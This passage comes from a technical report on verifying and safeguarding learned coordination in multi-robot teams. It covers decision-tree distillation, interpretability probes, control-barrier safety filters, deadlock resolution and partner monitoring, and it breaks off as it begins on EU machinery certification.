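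The role property is loose. A team passes if, at some point in the run, its farthest drone is more than twice as far from a target as its nearest drone, which could happen by accident. Even so, the team failed in 31.2% of runs. Farooq and Iqbal found no explicit assignment of roles in the trees and describe the drones' specialisation as opportunistic. None of the 18 properties specifies which of two drones should give way, so the results are evidence about the effects of coordination, not the convention behind it.

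### From the tree back to the network

All these figures describe the trees. To apply them to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound. If a tree and its network disagree on a share ε of choices, and a run has H steps, then

p<sub>network</sub> ≤ p<sub>tree</sub> + Hε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2.

The bound assumes that any disagreement could cause a collision. Since no probability can exceed 1, a bound of 4.2 rules out nothing, as the researchers acknowledge. The bound also covers only one drone's choices. Together, five drones make 1,000 choices in a full run and would depart from their trees about 21 times.

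Slightly better trees would not solve the problem. To keep the bound under 1%, a tree could disagree with its network on at most one choice in about 28,600. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 86,000 test choices with no disagreements. Only 7% of the actual disagreements occurred within 2 cells of another drone, but counting only those would still give a bound of about 30%, and would leave out wrong turns farther away, which can also put a drone on a collision course.

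The link to the real networks therefore rests on simulation. Farooq and Iqbal ran the networks 10,000 times and compared six properties with the model checker's results. The networks did slightly better on all six, with collisions in 0.2% of runs and all targets captured in 48.2%. The six did not include deadlock or role differentiation, so their respective figures of 0.8% and 68.8% were not checked this way.

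The simulation alone is enough to bound the networks' collision rate. A rate of 0.2% in 10,000 runs is about 20 collisions, which puts the networks' rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The trees are more useful for finding out which information the drones act on and which states lead to problems.

The pairwise figures are also weakened by their reliance on an estimate of how the rest of the team behaves, which the model needs because each drone in a pair reacts to the others. The researchers made this estimate from 1,000 recorded runs, grouping situations by a drone's region of the grid, its number of neighbours and their distance. The paper counts 48 kinds of situation, but the 16 regions, four neighbour levels and three distance ranges it lists would make 192. For seven drones, it allows an error of 0.08 percentage points in each of 21 pairs and states that this leaves the collision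 figure well below 1%, but the allowed errors total 1.68 points, which exceeds the 1% limit. Simulation suggests that the real error was far smaller, since the pairwise figures for seven drones summed to 0.41% and simulated runs gave 0.38%.

These estimates also come from one team of drones. If an operator replaced one drone's network with another version, the other drones might encounter behaviour that isn't in the recordings, and the researchers would have to record new runs.

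Farooq and Iqbal placed the drones at random over the whole grid, and they also note that the guarantee doesn't cover drones that start in a cluster or near the edge. A user can put different starting positions into the model without distilling the networks again, but the trees and the neighbour estimates would still come from runs with scattered starts, so they may be less accurate for a cluster. The grid also leaves out wind and momentum, so drones in the model can stop instantly in a cell, which real drones cannot do.

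The researchers propose replacing each estimated probability with a range and calculating the worst case. They expect this to raise the collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%. Using ranges would account for uncertainty about the neighbours, but not for differences between the tree and the network.

### Letting the tree control the robot

Distillation for verification began with VIPER, a method that avoids this gap. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER produces a decision tree that can replace the network, so that a proof about the tree is a proof about the controller. Bastani et al. tried to prove that the tree never misses the ball in a simplified version of the video game Pong. The checker found a case where it did, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer.

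Unlike plain copying, VIPER has the tree play the game itself while the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state. The tree's small mistakes can lead it into states that the network never visits, and recordings of the network contain no examples of how to recover from them.

VIPER also gives more weight to choices where a mistake is expensive. Suppose robot B makes 200 choices on each trip, and one of them is whether to enter the square. A tree that gets only that choice wrong agrees with the network 99.5% of the time and crashes. A tree that gets 20 choices wrong on an empty stretch of floor agrees 90% of the time and merely arrives late. VIPER weights each state s by

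V(s) − min<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a),

the difference between the reward expected from following the network and the reward expected from the worst available action. With the payoffs used earlier for the crossing, B earns 1 by waiting and loses 10 by colliding, so the weight at the square is 11. If the worst action on the empty floor costs 0.1, training will draw an example from the square 110 times as often. Bastani and colleagues prove that, without such weights, the policy with the higher agreement can be the worse one. Farooq and Iqbal's trees learned from recordings of the networks, with every disagreement counting equally, so their 97.9% is open to this objection.

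Trees that each work with the team's original networks can still fail with each other. Suppose each robot's network goes first whenever its partner hesitates. A tree that always waits would work with either network, but two such trees would wait forever. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by growing the agents' trees together, one level at a time. The algorithm predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do, and drops training examples in which too few of those trees would choose correctly. In three simulated tasks, the resulting teams coordinated better than teams whose trees were grown separately. Each tree had at most six levels, and so at most 64 outcomes, which a person could realistically read.

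Replacing the networks with Farooq and Iqbal's trees might lower the rate of capturing all targets from 48.2% to about 44%. That loss is modest given that the replacement would remove the transfer problem, although the neighbour estimates would remain uncertain. Switching to trees would be harder for robots that work from camera images, because somebody would first have to turn the images into features that a tree can use.

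A model checker can also work on the networks directly. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) describes a checker that queries the agents' networks in every state they can reach. For three agents collecting coins on a 4-by-4 grid, it took 47 seconds to calculate a collision probability of 36%. It did not finish checking a full battle in a game based on Pokémon within 24 hours. The agents in these games observe the full state and move in a fixed order, whereas robots at a crossing have to work out for themselves who moves first.

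### Maps of value and response

Inspection means keeping the original network and studying how its outputs change with its inputs. Geles and colleagues did this with the critic, a second network trained alongside each racing drone's policy to estimate how much reward the drone will earn from its current state. For four moments in a real overtaking manoeuvre, they changed the overtaking drone's position in the critic's input, point by point across a vertical plane, while keeping its speed and the opponents' positions fixed. They then coloured each point by the critic's estimate.

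The estimates were low near opponents, and the low areas stretched ahead of the opponents along their expected paths. This is good evidence that the critic accounts for where opponents are going. It receives their velocities, so it has the information to do this.

The map is weaker evidence about what the drone will do. The critic helps to train the policy but doesn't fly the drone, and the policy can steer into an area that the critic gives a low rating. Geles and colleagues point out that the map represents expected return "rather than a destination preference". A position may also get a low rating because it is a poor approach to the next gate. The critic's memory of the flight so far would also be different if the drone had flown to the new position.

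A later method can plot the policy's own response. Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, call it the Agent Response Map. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the scene at one moment.
2. Place a virtual agent at some point, invisible to the real agents so that they don't react to it.
3. Work out what the virtual agent would observe there and feed this into the trained network.
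4. Colour the point according to the output, and repeat for every other point.

Mi and colleagues first mapped the critic's values for simulated robots that arrange themselves to fill a shape. The high values were in the empty centre at first and moved to the edges as the centre filled, which fits the way the robots spread out.

They then studied prey that learned to escape from predators. The prey lost 1 point when a predator touched them and small amounts for using energy. They earned nothing for staying together, yet they formed groups. The map showed how sharply a prey would turn at each point. It had a clear edge along the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, the line on which the two nearest predators are equally far away. The map's gradient, a measure of how abruptly the response changes, was about 40 near this line and below 5 elsewhere. Prey also gathered near the line, at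 an average distance of about 0.05, compared with roughly 0.10 for three hand-designed models of animal groups.

The researchers conclude that the prey had implicitly learned this geometry and used the line as a destination. A simpler explanation also fits. Each prey's observation lists the predators in order of distance, so the first two entries switch places exactly at the line. A policy that just turned away from the first predator on the list would produce the same edge in the map and also drive prey towards the line. The map predicts well how prey will turn, but it is consistent with both explanations. A tester could distinguish them by keeping a prey in place and swapping the first two predators in its input. If the prey then turned the other way, the order of the list would be driving the response.

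### Roles in a network's attention

Some networks contain numbers that look like a direct record of who attends to whom. In an attention layer, agent i gives each teammate j a weight

α<sub>ij</sub> = softmax<sub>j</sub>( (W<sub>Q</sub>x<sub>i</sub>) · (W<sub>K</sub>x<sub>j</sub>) / √d ),

where x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub> describe the two agents, the matrices W<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub> come from training, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. The softmax function makes each agent's weights add up to 1. A teammate with a higher weight contributes more to the information that the agent acts on.

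In *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Hong (2026) tested whether these weights reveal the roles agents have learned. Teams of three fought simulated battles based on the game StarCraft II. Each team had a ranged attacker (Strike), a front-line fighter (Vanguard) and a Support unit, and every agent received role labels for itself and its teammates. Hong averaged the weights by role over five training runs.

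| Agent | Teammate with the higher weight | Teammate with the lower weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Support (0.527) | Vanguard (0.473) |
| Vanguard | Strike (0.565) | Support (0.435) |
| Support | Strike (0.633) | Vanguard (0.367) |

Hong predicted that Strike would attend mostly to Support. It did so in four of the five runs, but the average difference is small, and an earlier analysis of three runs found the opposite. Hong writes in the poster that three runs are too few to support a claim about routing. Another run of the same training may produce a different pattern, so an auditor should calculate the table from the weights of the actual robots.

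The paper mainly claims that attention makes roles 4.5 times as distinct as simpler networks do. It measures this by the standard deviation of the table's entries, reported as 0.246 for attention and 0.055 for the simpler networks. The published weights give 0.246 only if the calculation includes a zero for each role's weight on itself. With those zeros included, agents that divided their attention equally would score 0.236, so most of the figure comes from the zeros. Without them, the six remaining entries have a standard deviation of 0.087. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the agents had learned distinct roles.

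Hong also notes that attention weights are not causal explanations, and checked them by blanking out one teammate at a time and measuring how much the agent's choice of action changed. The size of the change correlated with the attention weights at 0.976 within each role and 0.655 overall. This is better evidence than the weights alone because it measures an effect on the agent's choices.

Explaining the attention weights can add more uncertainty. *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026) uses a second model to show which features drive these weights in a swarm of real drones, but that model accounts for only about 62% of the weights' variation.

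### Changing the inputs or the network itself

In the earlier replays, testers changed the scene by delaying or removing robot A. They can also change a single input to help narrow down what information a robot uses.

Mi and colleagues tried several interventions, which support different conclusions. New prey trained without observing their neighbours' orientation still moved in the same direction as one another, while those trained without the relative positions of others did not coordinate at all. This shows which information training needs, but the original prey could observe orientation and may have used it. In another test, the researchers kept the original policy but fixed its acceleration at the maximum. The prey still formed groups, which is direct evidence that these prey did not need to vary their acceleration to do so.

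A third test shows how an intervention can go wrong. To separate the effect of walls from that of predators, Mi and colleagues set the nearest predator's relative position to (0, 0), so that each prey would perceive a predator at its own position. The prey avoided the walls and swirled round the enclosure. But the observations also use zeros as filler when there are fewer predators to report, so the network may have treated the altered input as an absence of predators. Prey also swirl when there are no predators. Before changing an input, a tester has to find out what its values meant during training.

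Testers can also intervene on activations, the numbers a network calculates between its input and its output. They often start with a probe, a simple model trained to predict some fact from the activations. At the crossing, a probe might predict from B's activations whether A will go first. Success would show only that the activations contain this information. For example, A's speed is in B's input, so a probe might find it in the activations even if B's choice never depended on it. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) therefore recommends following a probe with *activation patching*, in which the tester replaces activations from one run with those from another.

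Suppose B brakes when A approaches and drives on when the crossing is empty. The tester copies the activations of one layer from the first run into the second. If B now brakes at the empty crossing, those activations are enough to cause braking. If copying the layer's activations from the second run into the first stops B from braking for A, the braking depended on the activations that were replaced. Copying smaller groups of activations can show where in the network the response arises.

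Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes and interventions on an agent that solves Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it, and in which direction. The predictions were far more accurate when the probes used the network's activations than when they used the puzzle's visible state. By altering the plan in the activations, the researchers could steer the agent into following a new one. This is strong evidence that the agent acted on an internal plan, but it had no partner to respond to.

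With several agents, the tester has to let the encounter continue after the intervention. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models, explains that one altered action changes the history on which later decisions depend. If patching makes B hesitate for a moment, A may enter the square, and B then has a real reason to wait. A tester who looked only at B's first altered action would miss this, while looking only at the outcome might lead the tester to attribute a delay that A caused to the patched activations.

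Designers can make such tests easier by building the network around concepts that people have named. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes such policies for teams. A tester can overwrite a concept, such as a teammate's position, and see whether the team performs worse. This can show whether the agents are coordinating and expose "lazy" agents that leave the work to others.

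Patching is also possible in robot models far too large for current proof methods. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) replaces some of the signals that pass from a model's vision and language part to the part that controls movement. The new signals come from a run in which the instruction asked for a different object. The paper then measures how far the robot's path shifts towards that object, using the same random numbers in both runs. The same method could test whether a model such as Figure's slows down because of its partner, provided the examiner can access the network's activations.

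### Records for repeating the analysis

An outside auditor can repeat these analyses only if the maker has kept the right records.

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights of every policy, and of any critic used for maps | Another run of the same training may produce a different convention |
| Training partners, including saved earlier versions | They determine which kinds of behaviour are familiar to the policy |
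| Random seeds for training, testing and action choice | Without them, a change in behaviour may be due to chance |
| Each robot's observations, including messages | A video shows the scene but not what each robot's sensors registered |
| Each robot's chosen actions, and what its motors did | The two can differ if a wheel slips or another component intervenes |
| Versions of the policy software, simulator and checking tools | An update can change the result even if the weights stay the same |

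Some published studies already provide part of this. Gross gives the training seed and the version of the model checker. Geles and colleagues have released motion recordings of their races, so others can check the flights, but redrawing the value maps would also require the critic's weights. To repeat their training with the same partners, an auditor would need the league's 20 fixed policies, about 55 saved versions of the learning policy, and the rule for choosing among them.

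The auditor also has to know that the files are the ones the maker tested. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers generated their test cases from a recorded seed and stored them with content hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. They also archived the exact change they made to the network's activations and reused it in every experiment. A robot maker could do the same with its weights, test encounters and interventions.

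Logging observations can take little storage. In a four-drone race, each of the Zurich drones receives 57 numbers 50 times a second. At four bytes per number, that is about 41 megabytes an hour per drone. Camera images take much more space, but a maker could keep full records only for the minutes around each encounter. If the policy has a memory, the log should include the memory's contents at the start of each recording. The auditor can then recalculate the memory at every later step from the observations, as long as none are missing.

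## Guarding learned coordination while robots operate

Inspecting a network requires access to its weights, and engineers must repeat the inspection after every update. They can instead leave the network unchanged and add a separate component called a safety filter. If the network proposes an action that would break a stated limit, the filter changes the action. The filter's calculation need not grow with the network, so engineers can check the filter thoroughly even when the network has billions of parameters.

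### A barrier between two robots

Many filters use a control barrier function, the kind of function with which Remy and colleagues measured each agent's share of an adjustment. Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, write it for two robots as

h = ‖p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>‖² − d²,

where p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the robots' positions and d is the smallest distance allowed between their centres. If the robots have velocities v<sub>A</sub> and v<sub>B</sub>, then h changes at the rate

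ḣ = 2(p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>) · (v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub>).

For robots that control their speed directly, the filter requires ḣ ≥ −αh, where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. As the robots approach the limit, h may fall only more and more slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Robots that start far enough apart therefore stay that way. If the network's proposed action u<sup>raw</sup> breaks the condition, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies it:

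minimise ‖u − u<sup>raw</sup>‖² subject to ḣ + αh ≥ 0.

Suppose A and B are each 2 metres from the centre of the warehouse crossing, A to the south and B to the west, and both networks output commands to drive straight on at 1 metre per second. Let d be 1 metre and α be 1 per second, and ignore the time the robots need to change speed. The squared distance between them is 2² + 2² = 8, so h is 8 − 1² = 7. At those speeds h would fall by 8 per second, which exceeds the limit of αh = 7. The robots can change only their speeds, so the condition is 4(v<sub>A</sub> + v<sub>B</sub>) ≤ 7, and the two speeds can add up to at most 1.75 metres per second. The smallest correction lowers each speed by 0.125, so both robots drive at 0.875 metres per second.

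A moment later they are closer, and the filter slows them again. After five seconds each robot is 0.72 metres from the centre, moving at less than 2 centimetres per second. Neither ever crosses, so the filter has preserved the safety property but not the liveness property. The same thing happens to two filtered robots that meet head-on in a doorway.

### Who does the avoiding

In that example, one filter set both robots' speeds. If each robot runs its own filter, that filter has no information about the other robot's next action, so engineers have to decide in advance how to divide responsibility for avoiding a collision. An equal split is common, and at the crossing it gives the same speeds as the joint filter. The table shows the results of other arrangements from the same starting point.

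| Who slows down to satisfy the condition | First speeds of A and B (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot does half | 0.875 and 0.875 | Both stop about 0.7 m from the centre |
| B does everything | 1 and 0.75 | A crosses, while B slows to 0.16 m/s and is back at full speed after 2.7 s |
| Each robot does everything, assuming that the other will not slow | 0.75 and 0.75 | Both stop about 1.4 m from the centre |
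| Each robot leaves everything to the other | 1 and 1 | They break the distance limit after 1.3 s and collide |
| A does half and B has no filter | 0.875 and 1 | B crosses first, while A slows to about 0.1 m/s |

Two safety filters that each work as designed can still let their robots collide if their designers made different assumptions about how the robots split responsibility for avoiding each other. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2026) requires at least one robot in every pair to enforce the collision-avoidance condition. To estimate its partner's acceleration, each robot assumes an equal and opposite manoeuvre if the two can communicate, and no manoeuvre if they cannot. The paper proves that a team stays collision-free when one robot per pair does the avoiding, but only if that robot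 does not overestimate how much its partner's action will help.

A got through the crossing safely with an unfiltered partner, B, because stopping was enough to avoid a collision. In a narrow corridor, A would stop and B would drive into A.

Splitting the duty to avoid collisions equally can also demand more than a less manoeuvrable robot can do and leave a more agile one underused. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) therefore allocates the duty by each robot's ability to accelerate away.

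Real robots need time to brake, so filters for them put a limit on acceleration:

ḧ + (λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>)ḣ + λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>h ≥ 0,

where ḧ is the rate at which ḣ changes and the engineers choose the positive numbers λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>. The required braking may exceed what the brakes can deliver. With several neighbours, the conditions can also contradict one another, for instance when a robot must brake for one ahead and speed up for one behind. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) names this as a common limitation of earlier methods. The filter then has no permitted action to choose.

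### Keeping a way to stop

A backup controller avoids that dead end by making sure that a simple manoeuvre, usually braking, is always still available. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, give each robot a braking manoeuvre that suits its wheels and steering. Before an action goes ahead, their filter calculates where it would take the robots and whether they could all brake to a stop from there without coming too close. If not, the filter mixes the action with braking,

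u = u<sup>backup</sup> + λ(u<sup>proposed</sup> − u<sup>backup</sup>),

and tries smaller values of λ, from 1 down to 0, until one passes.

In simulation, the researchers sent teams of mixed robots to random destinations, with 50 trials for each team size. The proposed actions came from a hand-written controller, not a learned policy. Each cell gives the share of robots that arrived and the share of trials in which any two robots broke the separation limit.

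| Filter | 10 robots | 20 robots | 30 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter with braking backup | 98.0%, 0% | 92.0%, 0% | 85.6%, 0% |
| Barrier filter alone | 98.0%, 2% | 94.2%, 52% | 90.2%, 86% |
| Barrier filter that expects the worst of every neighbour | 55.8%, 10% | 21.7%, 90% | 6.7%, 100% |

A breach can occur without a collision. With the barrier filter alone and 30 robots, the deepest breach in a trial averaged 7 centimetres, and for most of the robots the limit included an allowance of 10 or 20 centimetres each. Fifty trials without a breach only bound the breach rate at about 6%, but Kim and colleagues also prove that the backup keeps robots apart at every control step. The proof assumes that any two robots can still brake safely when they come into range.

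The poor result of the most cautious filter matters for mixed fleets, where it seems prudent to assume the worst of unfamiliar robots. If all the robots in a crowd plan this way, they may run out of permitted actions, as the results of Kim and colleagues suggest. *Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies worst-case planning to robot arms, including in a doorway. Its planner needs no knowledge of the other robots' policies, and an arm makes its most evasive move if it finds no safe plan.

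The braking backup works only if the robots coordinate their corrections. When each robot chose its own λ, 26 of the 50 trials with 30 robots included a pair whose choices were acceptable separately but whose combined motion failed the braking test. Using a common λ for each connected group eliminated these failures, but it requires the robots in the group to exchange the results of their checks, even if they learned to work without messages.

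### Shields and learned barriers

A shield does a similar job for systems with a finite number of states. It either removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. Adalat and colleagues run one shield per robot, using contracts that require each robot to meet certain guarantees. They certify a library of contracts in advance, and a learning algorithm picks the one that gives the team the most reward. At the crossing, the library could contain "B waits for A" and "A waits for B". Training would then determine which robot waits, but an auditor could read which contract the robots were using. Both robots must switch contracts together, or each might rely on a guarantee that the other no longer meets.

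The barrier can also be a neural network. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) describes training one alongside the policy. The network treats nearby robots as points in a graph, so it can take any number of neighbours. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, proved that a single function of this kind can keep a team of any size safe, and tested their version on a swarm of real drones. The theorem applies only if the function meets the barrier condition everywhere, but training only reduces violations on sampled states, so somebody would still have to verify the network before relying on it as a guard.

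A successor, described in *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), evaluates safety from each drone's local observations and uses the learned barrier to block training updates that would break the limits. The barrier shapes the policy during training, so engineers who want a check during flight have to add one.

### Removing the filter

A safety filter can hide how unsafe a policy is. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used a standard method to train robots with a filter in place, then removed the filter. The robots collided in 98% of episodes. During training, the filter had turned many different proposed actions into the same corrected action, so the networks were never trained on the consequences of bad proposals. An operator whose filtered fleet has a perfect record therefore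 knows little about the underlying policy, unless the filter logs each correction.

The researchers wanted to remove the filter because a joint filter needs every robot's state and proposed action. For 20 robots, the filter took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between decisions, while their policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot. They trained the networks to imitate the filter, including in artificial near-collision states that filtered training never reaches. Policies with local sensing then had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter, 600 with a single robot among obstacles and 1,200 with three robots. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes.

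Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how much imitation error is tolerable for robots that control their speed directly. With α at 1 per second and a safety margin of 10 centimetres, two robots cannot collide if they never approach each other more than 0.1 metres per second faster than the filter would allow. An engineer can calculate this excess for any given state, but has to know that it stays within that limit in every state the robots will reach.

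### Getting filtered robots moving again

Safety layers often leave robots safe but stuck. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) reports that adding a safety layer to simple goal-seeking raised the safety rate above 96% in all six simulated tasks, but the agents often got stuck or took poor routes. Adding a learned policy to choose their intermediate goals raised the success rate by more than 35 percentage points in two tasks and more than 50 in another. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) leaves obstacles out of its scaling tests because GCBF+ is known to deadlock near them.

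Some methods intervene only after robots have stalled. In *FORMULA* (2026), four simulated robots with learned barriers stalled in front of an intersection, and an event-triggered mechanism shifted their target positions to get them moving again. The stall detector has to distinguish a deadlock from a robot that is properly waiting its turn.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, build a preference into the filter. If u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> are two robots' accelerations, the filter minimises a cost that includes a term proportional to

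(q<sub>12</sub> − q<sub>21</sub>)(u<sub>2</sub> − u<sub>1</sub>).

When q<sub>12</sub> is larger than q<sub>21</sub>, the cost is lower if robot 2 accelerates less, so robot 2 tends to yield. The researchers prove that the robots cannot all stop before any has crossed, provided that one robot has preference over every other and each robot's own controller would move it off from rest. The other robot can still go first, as it did when the favoured robot braked in an emergency 10 metres from the centre. If the favoured robot failed inside the conflict zone, the other would stop at the edge and stay there. The method needs a central computer, and the published simulations involve only two robots. The simulations use a 4-metre margin around the centre for robots with a radius of 1 metre, to allow for limited brakes.

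*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) presents a way for robots to coordinate without a central computer, messages or assigned priorities. Each robot keeps to its path and changes only its speed, using a number z that is positive when it should speed up and negative when it should slow down. It predicts which robot will reach the conflict zone first and adjusts z accordingly. If robot A is a centimetre closer than robot B, A speeds up slightly and B slows slightly, which increases A's predicted lead and pushes their z values further apart. As the conflict becomes urgent, this feedback overcomes the damping that would return z to zero, so a tie cannot last. Small differences grow in a similar way during training, but here they grow within a single encounter.

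In 250 simulated runs with 4 to 32 agents, every agent reached its goal without breaking the separation limit. Sinhmar and colleagues also tested six real robots, using a motion-capture system to track their positions. One robot passed first in one run and last in another, although each robot's starting position differed by only 0.8 to 2.5 centimetres between the two runs. An observer may therefore be unable to predict which robot will go first. The guarantee requires every robot to use the method and excludes head-on meetings, such as two robots facing each other in a doorway.

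### Noticing that a partner is different

A monitor can warn a robot that its partner isn't following the expected convention. In the earlier example of a successful yield, B began to slow when A was 3 metres from the square. A monitor on A could therefore raise an alarm if B has not slowed by the time A is 2.5 metres away. Robots that yield later but still safely would also set it off. Waiting longer avoids those false alarms, but A must still have room to stop, which takes 0.7 metres if it needs 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared.

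A more general monitor predicts how a familiar partner would move and raises an alarm when the actual movement differs too much. The robot could then do all the avoiding itself, as if its partner had no filter. This would be a sensible default, although if two robots both did it, they would stop.

Kim and colleagues measured how much warning their braking test gives by running robots with the barrier filter alone and checking whether the test failed in the two seconds before each breach of the separation limit. When the test considered only distance, it warned of 67% to 77% of breaches, typically 0.10 to 0.15 seconds ahead. When it also considered how fast the robots were closing, it warned of 98% to 100%, typically 0.85 seconds ahead. A robot braking from 1 metre per second at 2 metres per second squared stops in 0.5 seconds, so the longer warning leaves enough time to act. The researchers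 don't report how often the test failed when no breach followed. Without that figure, the high detection rates don't show that the test can distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones, because a constant alarm would also precede every breach.

False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a partner fails to yield in 1 encounter in 1,000, and a monitor catches 98% of these failures but reacts to 2% of normal encounters. In 100,000 encounters it raises 98 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. If each false alarm stops a robot for 10 seconds, the fleet loses about five and a half hours of work. A stopped robot may also look unfamiliar to the robots behind it and set off their monitors. If every alarm calls a person, the calls can overwhelm the staff, as happened at Waymo during the power cut.

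Operators can get a warning more easily from the filter's log. If the filter corrects robots far more often when they meet robots running a different software version than when they meet robots running the same one, the two versions' conventions probably conflict, and operators can separate the two groups before any robots collide.

### Adding a small protocol

In the table of filter arrangements, the crossing worked smoothly when B did all the avoiding and A drove on. Engineers can produce that result by giving every robot a unique priority number and making the robot with the lower number do all the avoiding. TCAS breaks ties similarly, by transponder address. Because one robot always has the highest number, a ranking also works when four robots arrive together, where yielding to the right fails.

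The robots have to learn each other's numbers, by radio or from a visible marker. Until a robot has its partner's number, it should do all the avoiding itself. A lost message then causes a standstill at worst, whereas a robot that assumed its partner would yield could cause a collision. Autenrieb and Spiller propose a more flexible protocol, an auction in which each robot sends a bid estimating how far it would have to depart from its intended motion. The robot with the lower estimate takes on the duty to avoid the other.

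A central controller can decide which robot enters the square first, instead of leaving that to the robots. Under VDA 5050, an interface standard from German industry associations, the controller sends each vehicle a route as a list of points and releases only part of it. The vehicle must stop at the last released point. If the controller never releases the square to two robots at once, a learned policy only has to drive between the released points. This approach depends on the controller and its radio link, and every vehicle has to support the standard.

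Robots carrying an object together must time their movements closely as well as make them in the right order. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated 54-kilogram humanoid that followed its leader by sensing the pull on a shared object. The follower had to step within about 0.72 seconds to keep the pair stable, but it began after about 1.3 seconds, and the leader fell.

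*Heave-Ho* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) solved this with spoken commands. The leader selects the team's next movement from a short list, such as lifting, taking a step or turning, and announces it through a loudspeaker. The other robots recognise the command through their microphones, and the whole team starts at the next slot in a shared timetable. The slots are far enough apart that small differences in when the robots hear the command don't matter. A learned policy on each robot then handles balance, grip and the forces in the shared load, without exchanging messages or observing its partners' states. The researchers trained the policy with two identical robots and used it unchanged in simulated teams of up to ten.

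Real teams completed 92 of 100 trials, including 46 of the 50 without a person among the carriers. The hardest task was carrying a box upstairs with a person (7 of 10). These results are better evidence of joint carrying than of autonomous planning, because two of the scores exactly match those the paper reports elsewhere for a human operator choosing the movements. Those scores are for two robots, which succeeded in 9 of 10 trials at a narrow door and 10 of 10 in an L-shaped corridor. When the learned planner chose the movements, the scores were 6 and 7 out of 10.

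In a separate comparison on five tasks, the Heave-Ho planner completed 43 of 50 trials, while a rival system, CHORUS, completed 6. Each CHORUS robot chose its own movements and started them whenever it was ready. All 6 successes were in a handover task where the robots barely had to move together. Timing is a likely reason for the gap, but the CHORUS robots could also choose conflicting movements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

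The spoken protocol needs a fairly quiet room. The paper does not describe followers confirming commands, so a robot that misses "lift" may leave its partner to lift alone. But an investigator could record the commands and compare them with what each robot did and when, which is impossible for a convention that exists only in the weights.

### What remains for the policy to settle

| Guard | What the guard settles | What it leaves to the learned policy |
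|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter with an equal split | How quickly robots may approach each other | Who goes first, and whether anyone does |
| Braking backup | That nearby robots can still stop safely | The same, until the room to stop runs out |
| Shield with certified contracts | Which promises the robots must keep | The choice among permitted actions and, during training, among contracts |
| Partner monitor | When to stop relying on a partner | How to yield to a familiar one |
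| Priority number built into the filter | Who goes first | Speed and route, within the filter's limits |
| Central fleet controller | Who may enter a conflict zone, and when | Driving between released points |
| Spoken commands | What the team does next and when it starts | Balance, grip and sharing the load |

The guard also changes which tests matter most. With an equally split barrier filter, two robots that learned opposite conventions will probably stop instead of colliding, so testers who swap partners should focus on measuring waiting times. If the filter includes a priority number, the order no longer depends on which training run produced the weights, so testers can spend less time on pairs of software versions and more on lost messages, duplicate numbers and robots that break down in the square.

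## What certification requires and what learned coordination can meet

The choice of guard also affects who has to approve the robots. In the European Union, a manufacturer must put a CE marking on a machine before selling it. For most machines, the manufacturer itself checks that the machine meets the legal requirements and takes responsibility for the result. For a few kinds, it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess machines. Whether a robot with a trained network needs a notified body depends on what the network does.

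### Safety functions in European machinery law

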